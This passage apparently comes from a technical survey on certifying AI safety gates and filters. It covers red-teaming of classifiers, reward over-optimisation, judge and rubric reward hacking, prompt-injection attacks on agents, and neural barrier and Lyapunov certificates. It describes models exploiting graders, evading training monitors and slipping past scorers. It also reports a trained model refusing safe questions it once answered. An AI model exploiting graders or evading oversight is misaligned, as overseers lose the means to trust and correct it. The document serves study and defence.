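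Erase-and-check can prove a bound on the filter's miss rate when text is added to a harmful prompt. The operator sets the filter's threshold for a 2% miss rate on unaltered harmful prompts, then runs the filter at that threshold on every shortened version of the incoming prompt. The miss rate stays at or below 2% for any addition of up to r tokens. The method requires more computation and produces more refusals, and its guarantee does not cover paraphrase.

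Ray also proves that guaranteeing no misses can force a gate to refuse every action. This happens if attackers can give harmful actions any score in the range that safe actions occupy, because then no score is unique to safe actions.

### Testing against one named attack

When no proof is available, an operator can still get a statistical bound for a particular attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, do this for image classifiers. An attack program has settings, such as its number of steps, and the operator doesn't know which ones an attacker will choose. The test fixes the attack and the maximum size of the change, and then proceeds as follows:

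1. Draw n labelled images at random and run the attack on all of them with one choice of settings.
2. Count the images that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.
3. Calculate a p-value, which limits the probability of a count this low if the attack's true success rate were above a limit α.
4. Repeat for the other settings and keep the largest p-value.
5. Certify the model if that p-value is at most ζ.

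In Feng and colleagues' test of 1,000 images, a model passes if the worst settings succeed on no more than about 80. If the true success rate of some settings is above 10% (α), the model has at most a 5% (ζ) chance of passing. The test needs no correction for multiple attempts, as picking the best of twenty gates would, because an unsafe model can pass only if its worst settings pass their own test.

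Running every combination of settings can be slow, so Feng and colleagues use a search algorithm to look for the worst one. Because the search may not find it exactly, their proof requires a p-value somewhat below ζ.

An operator could run the same test on a harm gate using only harmful cases. The operator would need to add the result to the ordinary miss rate, because the test doesn't count cases the gate already missed before the attack. The result would also apply only to the named attack at the tested size. A different attack may succeed far more often, so the certificate gives no upper bound on the miss rate over the whole perturbation set.

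### What thousands of hours of attacks showed

Chatbot gates in commercial use have no certificate against rewording, so their developers rely on people trying to break them. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on the first version of Anthropic's gate, describes a programme in which about 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

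The gate still let some harmful requests through. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question at that level of detail, and four included one to the hardest. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version refused far less traffic and blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks on chemical weapons questions, but the testers had not tested that version.

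Cunningham and colleagues then tested a gate of the first design with a much lower refusal rate. After an average of 27 hours, testers found four methods for getting answers to every question at half detail, so the prototype's clean record didn't carry over to a usable gate of the same design.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their gates by the number of serious bypasses, meaning methods that answered more than five of the eight questions at half detail:

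| Gate | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Bypasses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One scorer that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The final version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one bypass. If attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would be 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the first design's rate. If those two gates were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance of the final one having at most one of their 14 combined bypasses. But the attempts weren't independent, because testers build on what they learn. The questions and rewards also changed during the project.

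The 2025 paper gives other reasons for caution. The testers were only a sample of possible attackers, and they were paid once an answer reached half the full level of detail, so they had little reason to look for something stronger. Many of the most successful reports exploited the way the programme graded answers more than any weakness in the gate.

The apparent universal jailbreak in one report was caused by an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending text to the user for up to 128 tokens after the scorer had flagged it. A proof about the scorer would not have revealed this error, because the scorer's output was correct.

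## Optimisation against the score

The operator's promised 2% miss rate is an average over harmful requests drawn at random. But attackers favour requests with low harm scores, and a model trained to score well tends to produce outputs with low harm scores. The scorer's mistakes are overrepresented among these cases.

### Repeated attempts

If a gate misses each harmful attempt with an independent probability of 2%, then:

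P(at least one miss in n attempts) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a scorer misses 2% of harmful attempts and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through passes one half at 35 attempts and reaches 87% at 100. To keep that chance at 2% over 100 attempts, the operator would need a miss rate of about 0.02% per attempt.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the gate is deterministic, resending a blocked request achieves nothing, but a wording that gets through once will get through every time. Limiting the number of attempts helps only if the attacker has to use the gate itself to find that wording. Someone with a copy of the scorer can score 100 wordings in private and send only the lowest-scoring one. The gate then receives a single request and, if the scores are independent, misses it 87% of the time. This request isn't exchangeable with the held-out cases, because those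 weren't selected for their low scores.

### Selecting on an imperfect rating

Developers select on scores too. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n candidate answers and the system keeps the one with the best score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that it more often gives answers that score well.

Suppose a learned safety rating, where higher means safer, equals true safety plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal numbers is 3.24 on average, so the top-rated of 1,000 candidates has an expected rating of 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. True safety and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of that rating on average. In a test on random candidates, the average error would be zero, but the top-rated candidate's rating exceeds its true safety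 by an average of 2.3.

Selection still helps in this example, because the chosen candidate's true safety is 2.3 and the average candidate's is 0. With independent normal errors, a higher rating always means more true safety on average. This is not always true if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

For example, if the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed and has a variance of 3, the best-rated of 1,000 candidates has an expected true safety of only about 0.35, and the best-rated of a million about 0.03. Normal errors with the same variance would give 1.6 and 2.4. With heavy tails, the top candidate almost always has a huge error, and a longer search finds a larger error.

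*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result that if the errors are independent of true safety and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true safety does, the expected true safety of cases rated above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when extra optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful, and shows that which version applies depends on the tail of the error.

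The effect of optimisation can depend on how errors relate to the true goal, as well as on the tail of the error distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example where large errors tend to occur when the true value is low, and optimisation drives the true value to zero. A harm scorer could have this problem if elaborate disguises lower its scores and appear mostly in harmful requests.

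Kwa and colleagues also tested two public reward models, which rate how good an answer is. The ratings looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. This suggests that the models' errors are light-tailed too, but the researchers doubt that these errors are independent of true quality.

### How over-optimisation was first measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a learned reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

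The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. To measure the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which describes how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. Its unit here is the nat. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the fitted curves were:

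- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, and sampling more candidates would lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

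Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also proved a ceiling on the true gain in a simplified model:

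gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling. More labels raise it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%. In the experiments, the best gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M, as the theory predicts, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

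### Judges under training pressure

Many developers now use a language model as a judge to decide whether an answer is right. Accepting a wrong answer is the equivalent of a miss by a harm gate. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The judges themselves never changed. Each judge's threshold accepted 80% of right answers at the start. For the model with half a billion parameters, the results included:

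| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Accuracy on new problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 33%, 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 33%, 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33%, 33% |

Even the best judge's rate of accepting wrong answers nearly tripled. Most of the answers it wrongly accepted were fluent solutions with a small mistake. In one, every step was right except the last sum, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. This model also showed no clear gain in a control run that rewarded truly correct answers, so the flat accuracy in the last row isn't evidence against the judge. The control run had no drop like the fall to 9% in the first row, so that fall does count against the judge used there.

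Graders that use checklists have the same problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using a language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models, not used in training, checked the same answers. The study compared two graders, and before training the weaker one wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria. During training with that grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

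A judge's error rates alone don't show which of its flaws a model will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that sometimes accept meaningless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". They multiplied how often the untrained model produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. A pattern that makes up 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns more reward than one that makes up 0.5% and fools it 90% of the time. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a flaw, the first pattern it exploited had the highest product, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six.

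Lyu and colleagues had taught the models these patterns beforehand to get enough examples, so the runs don't show how common such exploitation is. In four further runs, a rule blocked one pattern, but the model exploited another each time, which shows the limits of patching.

### Ensembles and cautious scores

One remedy is to combine several scorers, in the hope that the others will correctly rate a case that one gets wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine ratings: take the mean, take the worst, or take the mean minus a penalty that grows with the scorers' disagreement. Taking the worst rating protects against overestimates as long as at least one scorer is right.

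Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

cautious rating = −b × log(average of e^(−r/b) over the scorers' ratings r)

The cautious rating is close to the mean when b is large and close to the worst rating when b is small. Suppose eight scorers rate an answer 1 and two rate it −3. The mean is 0.2, the worst rating is −3, and the cautious rating with b = 1 is about −1.5. Lowering the rating when scorers disagree is useful only if their disagreement reflects real uncertainty. With five scorers, the variance estimate alone is typically off by about 71%.

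Shared errors are the main weakness of averaging several scorers. In the normal example, averaging five scorers with independent errors raises the true safety of the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates from 2.3 to 3.0. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five scorers raise it only to 2.6, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 2.65.

Real judges can share most of their errors. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using strict judges as the reward. On one set of questions, when one of four judges from different companies rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three did too in 76–88% of cases.

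Training then spreads these errors to similar questions. The 750 training questions included twelve that asked for the capital of a former state and that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. One judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training with that judge, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, on questions outside the training set. With a majority vote of five judges, it refused 95%. This result concerns needless refusals rather than misses, but it shows that voting doesn't remove a mistake the judges share. A harm scorer used in training could similarly teach a model to refuse a whole category of safe requests.

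Another kind of caution penalises unfamiliar answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract the prediction error from the rating. These were the results for the best of 512 candidates:

| Selection by | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder, unrelated tasks (BBH-Hard) |
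|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | 71.5% correct | 1.7% correct |
| Rating minus penalty | 81.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 22.1% |

On the unrelated tasks, ignoring the rating worked best, so the penalty reduced the damage but didn't make the rating useful. An attacker who knows the penalised rating can still optimise against it by searching for harmful cases that look familiar, and this method gives no bound on how many exist.

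### Limits on divergence

Developers often limit how far training may move a model from its original version. Such a limit does turn a static miss rate into a bound under optimisation. If the harmful cases after optimisation have a KL divergence of at most K from the ones behind the 2% figure, the new miss rate q satisfies:

q log(q/0.02) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.98) ≤ K

The miss rate can rise to 4.3% with K = 0.01, 11% with K = 0.1, and 43% with K = 1. From K = 3.9, there is no bound. The best-of-n experiments by Gao and colleagues reached K = 10. To guarantee a 2% miss rate at K = 1, the gate would need a static miss rate of about 10⁻²⁴, because making a very rare event happen 2% of the time adds little divergence.

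Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors make ratings heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average rating and almost no divergence from the original model, yet be no safer.

The experimental evidence for these limits is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on divergence worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. According to Yu and colleagues, methods that keep the whole distribution of answers close to the original are too conservative, because they also block unusual answers that are better. The ceiling from Aouad and colleagues implies that the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels, so doubling the labels would justify about 0.7 nats more.

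### Fresh labels and a separate certifying scorer

New labels on the optimised model's own outputs can correct errors that optimisation has exposed. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gold score. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 and a total distance of d = 5, four rounds would raise the score from 3.4 to 4.8. The calculation assumes that every round follows the same curve. Retraining also doesn't remove the loss from independent noise.

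Newly labelled data can also restore a statistical certificate. The operator freezes the optimised model, collects a random sample of the harmful outputs it produces, and uses them to set the threshold. The guarantee then holds for that version of the model, and further training requires a new sample. This method works less well against human attackers, because they can keep adapting after the threshold is set.

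The scorer must be tested on labels that were not used to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge tuned on 15 software projects agreed with human labels on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

The same principle applies to keeping the certifying scorer out of training. In every run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training grader's reward peaked at or near the end of training. When the model was trained with the weak grader, the separate panel's reward peaked much earlier. That model also lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench, an independent medical test, after step 200, but a developer watching only the training reward would have had no reason to stop training.

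A developer can easily lose the separation between training and certification by saving twenty versions of a model and releasing the one that the certifying scorer rates safest, which is best-of-n selection with n = 20. Even a separate scorer may share the training scorer's blind spots, as the judges in Yue and Vance's study did. Models can learn to avoid detection by a monitor used in training, and *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that exploitation grows more strategic as models become more capable.

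### When refusals change what happens next

A gate can also change the cases it receives even when no one selects on its score. Ray proves this with two simple systems. Their scorers have the same error rates at every threshold, and the systems behave identically without a gate. After a refusal, one stops safely and the other tries a new harmful action. To prevent all harm, the gate has to intervene more often in the second system. No number of records of the systems running without a gate can reveal this difference.

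The episode-level conformal threshold requires that refusals not affect later actions, because the operator sets it from episodes recorded without a gate, which contain no retries. If an agent makes ten further attempts after a refusal and the gate misses each with an independent probability of 2%, it misses at least one about 18% of the time. The operator can account for this by fixing the threshold first and then sampling harmful episodes with the gate running. A bound computed from those episodes includes the effect of refusals on that agent.

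Ray measured these effects by running an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model on AgentDojo, where text planted in emails or web pages tries to hijack the agent. Each condition had 949 episodes:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| Scorer with 3 billion parameters | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| Scorer with 7 billion parameters, higher threshold | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

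The first gate prevented most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the 560 office workspace episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but this gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. Across the whole benchmark, the second gate's reduction in attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

Ray then reran the 389 episodes from the three settings where attacks sometimes worked, and compared each episode with and without a gate. With the 3-billion-parameter scorer as the gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and five succeeded only with it. With the other gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to refusals, which can send the agent down a different path where another attack succeeds.

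Random variation may account for some of these cases. On the same 389 episodes, the first gate let through four attacks in the original run and nine in the rerun, while the number that got through without a gate fell from 45 to 38. Repeating each condition several times would show how many of the gate-only attacks were due to the gate.

A gate can refuse fewer safe actions, under the same limit on unsafe episodes, if it takes its earlier refusals into account. Ray solved a small two-step model exactly, allowing at most 5% of episodes to be unsafe. The best gate with a full memory of the episode refused an average of 0.55 safe actions per episode, while the best gate with a fixed threshold refused 1.14.

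Learning the effect of an intervention requires trying it. Zhang and colleagues replayed agents to the same point in a task and ran each available option from there. They trained a controller on the results to decide when to hand a household task to a stronger model. On 300 new tasks, the controller handed over 35% of the time and the agent succeeded in 45% of tasks, compared with 48% and 37% for a rule based on predicted failure. Replaying works in a simulator, but not after real actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

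### What Ray asks developers to report

Ray proposes a minimum reporting standard for gates that check an agent's actions. A developer should state:

1. the language in which the rules are written, which facts the gate can check exactly, and which information it trusts
2. the target miss and refusal rates at the threshold in use, as well as any AUC
3. whether the agent can tell that the gate has refused an action, with paired runs that could reveal changes in its behaviour
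4. for any certificate, which cases the developer used to set the threshold, why new cases should be exchangeable with them, and how much an attacker's changes to the scorer's input could raise the miss rate

If the paired runs show that refusals change the agent's behaviour, the results apply only to the gates that the developer ran. To predict how another threshold would perform, the developer then needs either a model of how the agent responds to refusals or another set of runs.

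## Invariance and soundness in neural certificates

A gate that checks each state for harm can let a system reach a state where harm has not happened yet but is already unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 30 m away, can brake at no more than 5 m/s², and has no room to steer. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m, so even with full braking the car hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. A scorer trained to recognise collisions would give the present state a low harm score, because no collision has happened yet.

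The gate has to step in earlier, while the car can still stop. Control engineers do this with functions of the system's state. If such a function meets certain conditions at each moment, the system stays safe however long it runs.

### Barrier functions

For the car, let v be the speed and a the strongest braking available, and define:

h = v²/(2a) − distance to the wall

The function h is the number of metres by which the car's stopping distance exceeds its distance from the wall. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 m to stop, so h = 10 when the wall is 30 m away. When the wall is 50 m away, h = −10 and the car can still stop. Like a harm score, h is higher in worse states, and its threshold is 0.

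A function h is a barrier function if it meets three conditions:

1. h ≤ 0 at every state where the system may start.
2. h > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever h ≤ 0, h rises by no more than −γh per second, where γ is a fixed positive number.

The third condition lets h rise while it is well below 0, but not once it reaches 0. Since h changes continuously, it would have to pass through 0 to become positive, so a system that starts with h ≤ 0 never reaches an unsafe state. The set of states with h ≤ 0 is therefore invariant.

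Full braking meets the third condition. Speed falls at rate a and distance falls at rate v, so the rate of change of h is:

(v/a) × (−a) + v = 0

A car that starts braking fully 50 m from the wall keeps h at −10 and stops 10 m short of it. If the car coasts instead, h rises by 20 per second and reaches 0 after half a second, which is the last moment to brake.

A safety filter can use the third condition to limit the driver's commands. If the car accelerates at u (negative when braking), h changes at a rate of v(1 + u/a). With γ = 0.5 and a speed of 20 m/s, the limits are:

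| Distance to the wall | h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | −40 | no acceleration |
| 60 m | −20 | braking of at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | −10 | braking of at least 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | full braking, 5 m/s² |

A larger γ lets the car brake later and harder. Full braking is available in every allowed state, so the filter always has a fallback command.

A barrier function allows no risk at any step, so its guarantee is as strong over a million steps as over 20. A limit on the miss rate weakens as the number of steps grows, so a conformal gate that allows a 2% risk over 20 actions has to limit the risk per action to 0.1%.

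A barrier function can be sound without being complete. Replacing a with 2.5 in the formula for h gives another valid barrier function for the same car, but it requires 80 m at 20 m/s, which rules out many states from which the car could stop. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which Dawson and colleagues compare with certificates, is a method for finding the exact boundary by treating control as a game against an adversary. The traditional solution uses a grid over all states, which is practical only for systems with few variables.

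### Lyapunov functions

A parked car meets the barrier conditions but never reaches its destination. To prove that a system reaches its goal, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves from any state other than the goal. The energy of a swinging pendulum with friction behaves roughly this way. If V falls by at least 10% at each step, it is below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system is certain to reach the goal.

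A Lyapunov function V can also prove safety. Since V never rises, a system that starts with V ≤ c keeps V ≤ c. If every unsafe state has V > c, then V − c separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and the system can't reach an unsafe state.

Safety and progress toward the goal can conflict. When they do, a filter that enforces conditions for both has to put safety first and relax the progress condition. Dawson and colleagues warn that the system can then get stuck where no safe direction leads closer to the goal.

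### Certificates for random systems

If chance affects the system, proving that it never reaches an unsafe state may be impossible, but a supermartingale certificate can limit the probability. This is a function B with four properties:

- B is never negative.
- B is at most 0.01 at the starting state.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its current value.

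The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1%. Let p be the probability of reaching one within some number of steps, and hold B fixed once that happens. The runs that reach an unsafe state contribute at least p × 1 to the average of B, and the others contribute at least 0. The average never exceeds 0.01, so p ≤ 0.01 for any number of steps.

For example, suppose a robot on a ramp moves 1 cm up or down at each step with equal probability. It stops for good if it reaches a dock at 0 cm and falls off if it reaches 100 cm. If it starts at 1 cm, B = position/100 meets all four conditions, and the 1% bound equals the true probability of falling off.

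The bound depends on knowing the probabilities. If the robot moves up 51% of the time instead of the modeled 50%, its chance of falling quadruples to 4.0%, and the certificate is no longer valid because the expected value of B now rises.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) reviews certificates of this kind for several properties, including safety, reaching a goal, and repeatedly returning to a set of states. Under most known rules, a certificate is sufficient to prove the property. Fewer results show that a certificate must exist whenever the property holds, so failing to find one usually doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

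### Training a network to be a certificate

An engineer can write down h for a car and a wall, but not for most robots. Older methods searched for polynomials and worked only for systems with polynomial equations. A neural network can represent a much wider range of functions. Training one requires no human labels beyond a definition of the unsafe set, because a computer can calculate from the system's equations whether a state violates a condition, and by how much.

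The training loss is the average violation over N sampled states:

loss = (1/N) × Σ max(violation at state xⱼ, 0)

Each condition has its own term of this form, with a weight that the developer chooses. Dawson and colleagues give the example of a satellite that has to stay close to another without hitting it. Its state has three position and three velocity coordinates. The researchers sampled 100,000 states and penalised the network for positive values at safe states, for negative values at unsafe ones, and wherever no available thrust met the third condition.

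A loss of zero on the samples does not prove that the conditions hold between them. In six dimensions, a grid of 100,000 points has fewer than seven points along each axis. If the conditions fail in one millionth of the space, 100,000 random samples have a 90% chance of all missing that part.

Testing 100,000 fresh states and finding no violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the conditions fail in less than 0.003% of the space. This bounds the volume of the region where they fail, but not the chance that the satellite enters it. If the controller tends to steer towards that region, the satellite may pass through it on every trip.

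Statistical learning theory gives similar bounds for trained networks. Dawson and colleagues say these bounds take little computation but are soft and often overly conservative. They cite a proof that the volume where a certificate fails shrinks to zero as the training data grow, but it applies only to systems already known to be stable.

### The learner and the verifier

To prove that a network meets the conditions at every state, developers usually combine training with a program that searches for violations:

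1. The learner trains the network on sampled states.
2. The verifier looks for any state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the training data and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid certificate.

The loop can also run out of time without a result. When that happens, the network may be invalid, or it may be valid but too hard to check.

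Many verifiers use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver searches for a state that violates the certificate's condition, for example one where h ≤ 0 and h rises too fast. If it proves that no such state exists, the certificate's condition holds everywhere.

Checking a neural certificate is difficult because there are so many cases. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, depending on the sign of its input, so 30 units have about a billion combinations. The survey by Dawson and colleagues reports that by 2022, SMT methods had handled certificates with up to 30 neurons, and a method based on integer programming had handled 16. More advanced tools for checking neural networks were limited to fewer than 200 neurons.

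### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Newer verifiers calculate a lower bound on the whole expression instead of going through these combinations. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one of the leading tools does this.

Suppose the verifier has to prove that F(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.1 is positive for every x from −1 to 1. Bounding each part separately gives ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and −x/2 ≥ −0.5, so F(x) ≥ −0.4. This bound is too low to prove that F is positive, because the two parts can't reach their lowest values at the same x.

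Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. On this interval, ReLU(x) ≥ αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2:

F(x) ≥ x/2 − x/2 + 0.1 = 0.1

So F is positive everywhere on the interval. In a larger network, the verifier bounds every curved step above and below with straight lines, then works backwards from the output to the input. This gives a single linear function that lies below F throughout a box of inputs. The linear function's lowest value is at a corner of the box, so finding it takes the same simple calculation that Kezins and colleagues used for their toxic-text boxes.

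If the bound isn't high enough, the verifier splits the box in two and bounds each half separately, a method called branch-and-bound. With α = 0, the bound in the example is −0.4. After a split at x = 0, the ReLU is always off in the left half and always on in the right, so both bounds are exact and equal 0.1.

Splitting continues only where the result is still unclear, whereas a Lipschitz grid usually has the same spacing everywhere. A graphics processor can also calculate bounds for tens of thousands of boxes at once. Li and colleagues describe a typical check that starts with a quick search for counterexamples, then tries once to bound the whole region, and only then splits it. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

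For a system that moves continuously, the third barrier condition involves the slope of the network as well as its output. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extended the method to bound slopes and compared it with the SMT solver dReal. Each row is a different system:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Time with bound propagation | Regions examined | Time with dReal |
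|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | no result |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | no result |

The fourth network has 512 hidden neurons, far more than the certificates verified by 2022 had. But the slowest check, which took 36 minutes, was for a network with only 128. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since the system's equations also matter.

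### Networks trained to be easy to verify

Learners usually remove violations at individual points, but verification requires tight bounds over whole boxes of states. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on the bounds themselves. Their program divides the state space into boxes, reduces the worst violation that the bounds allow in each, and splits the boxes that remain unproven. The final verifier starts from the resulting boxes instead of the whole space.

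They trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions and compared the results with those of the previous best method:

| System | State variables | Boxes in the final check | Verification time, before and after | Growth of the certified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | 14,196 | 25 s, 2.2 s | 2.4 times |
| Pendulum, state estimated from sensors | 4 | 134,187 | 94 s, 5.3 s | 2.0 times |
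| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 154 million | 1.1 hours, 49 s | 16 times |
| Same drone, state estimated from sensors | 8 | 2.7 billion | 8.9 hours, 0.8 hours | 164 times |

The figure of 164 is a ratio of volumes in eight dimensions, so a region of the same shape would be only 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The certified region is still only about 0.1% of the volume of the box that Shi and colleagues examined. The drone may also be stable outside this region, but the proof doesn't cover that.

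The check for the eight-variable drone was faster only when it reused the training boxes. Without them, it hadn't finished after 12 hours. The other checks in the table were faster than before even without the boxes, and the one for the six-variable drone took 144 seconds. The growth in the number of boxes also shows why scaling is hard, although the systems differ in more than their number of variables. Shi and colleagues list the restriction to low-dimensional systems as a limitation.

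Training on bounds can make a separate verifier unnecessary. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) calculates the loss from bounds on the worst violation over entire sets of states. A loss of zero proves that the conditions hold, because the bounds cover every state in those sets.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues' method found a valid certificate in all ten runs on each of 13 test systems with two to nine state variables. The nine-variable system took about one second on average, while one two-variable system took 19 seconds. They conclude that how complex a network must be depends more on the system's equations than on its number of variables. In a separate comparison of small networks, the simplest design never succeeded on that two-variable system but always did on a four-variable system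 with linear equations. The designs in that comparison had only about ten neurons, so the nine-variable result doesn't show that the method can handle large networks.

Dawson and colleagues mention certificates for groups of more than 1,000 robots. The robots have identical dynamics and share one certificate function, and the evidence that this function is valid everywhere includes a probabilistic bound. These results are therefore not directly comparable with an exhaustive proof for one drone.

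### Certificates written by language models

A certificate can be a formula instead of a neural network. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes the formula, and SMT solvers or the proof checker Lean verify it. The language model's mistakes can't make an invalid certificate pass, because these tools check the formula, not the model's reasoning. When a check fails, the language model receives the counterexample or error message and tries again.

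In one example, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc centred on (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and a barrier function equivalent to h = x₁² + x₂² − 1, which makes the unit circle the boundary. SMT solvers proved three of the four requirements. The fourth, that the system always moves inwards at the circle, involved a cosine that the solvers couldn't handle in time. The language model wrote a Lean proof of this requirement on its third attempt.

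The method verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems. SMT solvers alone could verify 59 of those certificates, and the other 22 needed Lean. Only 25 of the 105 systems had five or more state variables, so the progress is mainly in the kinds of equations that verifiers can handle.

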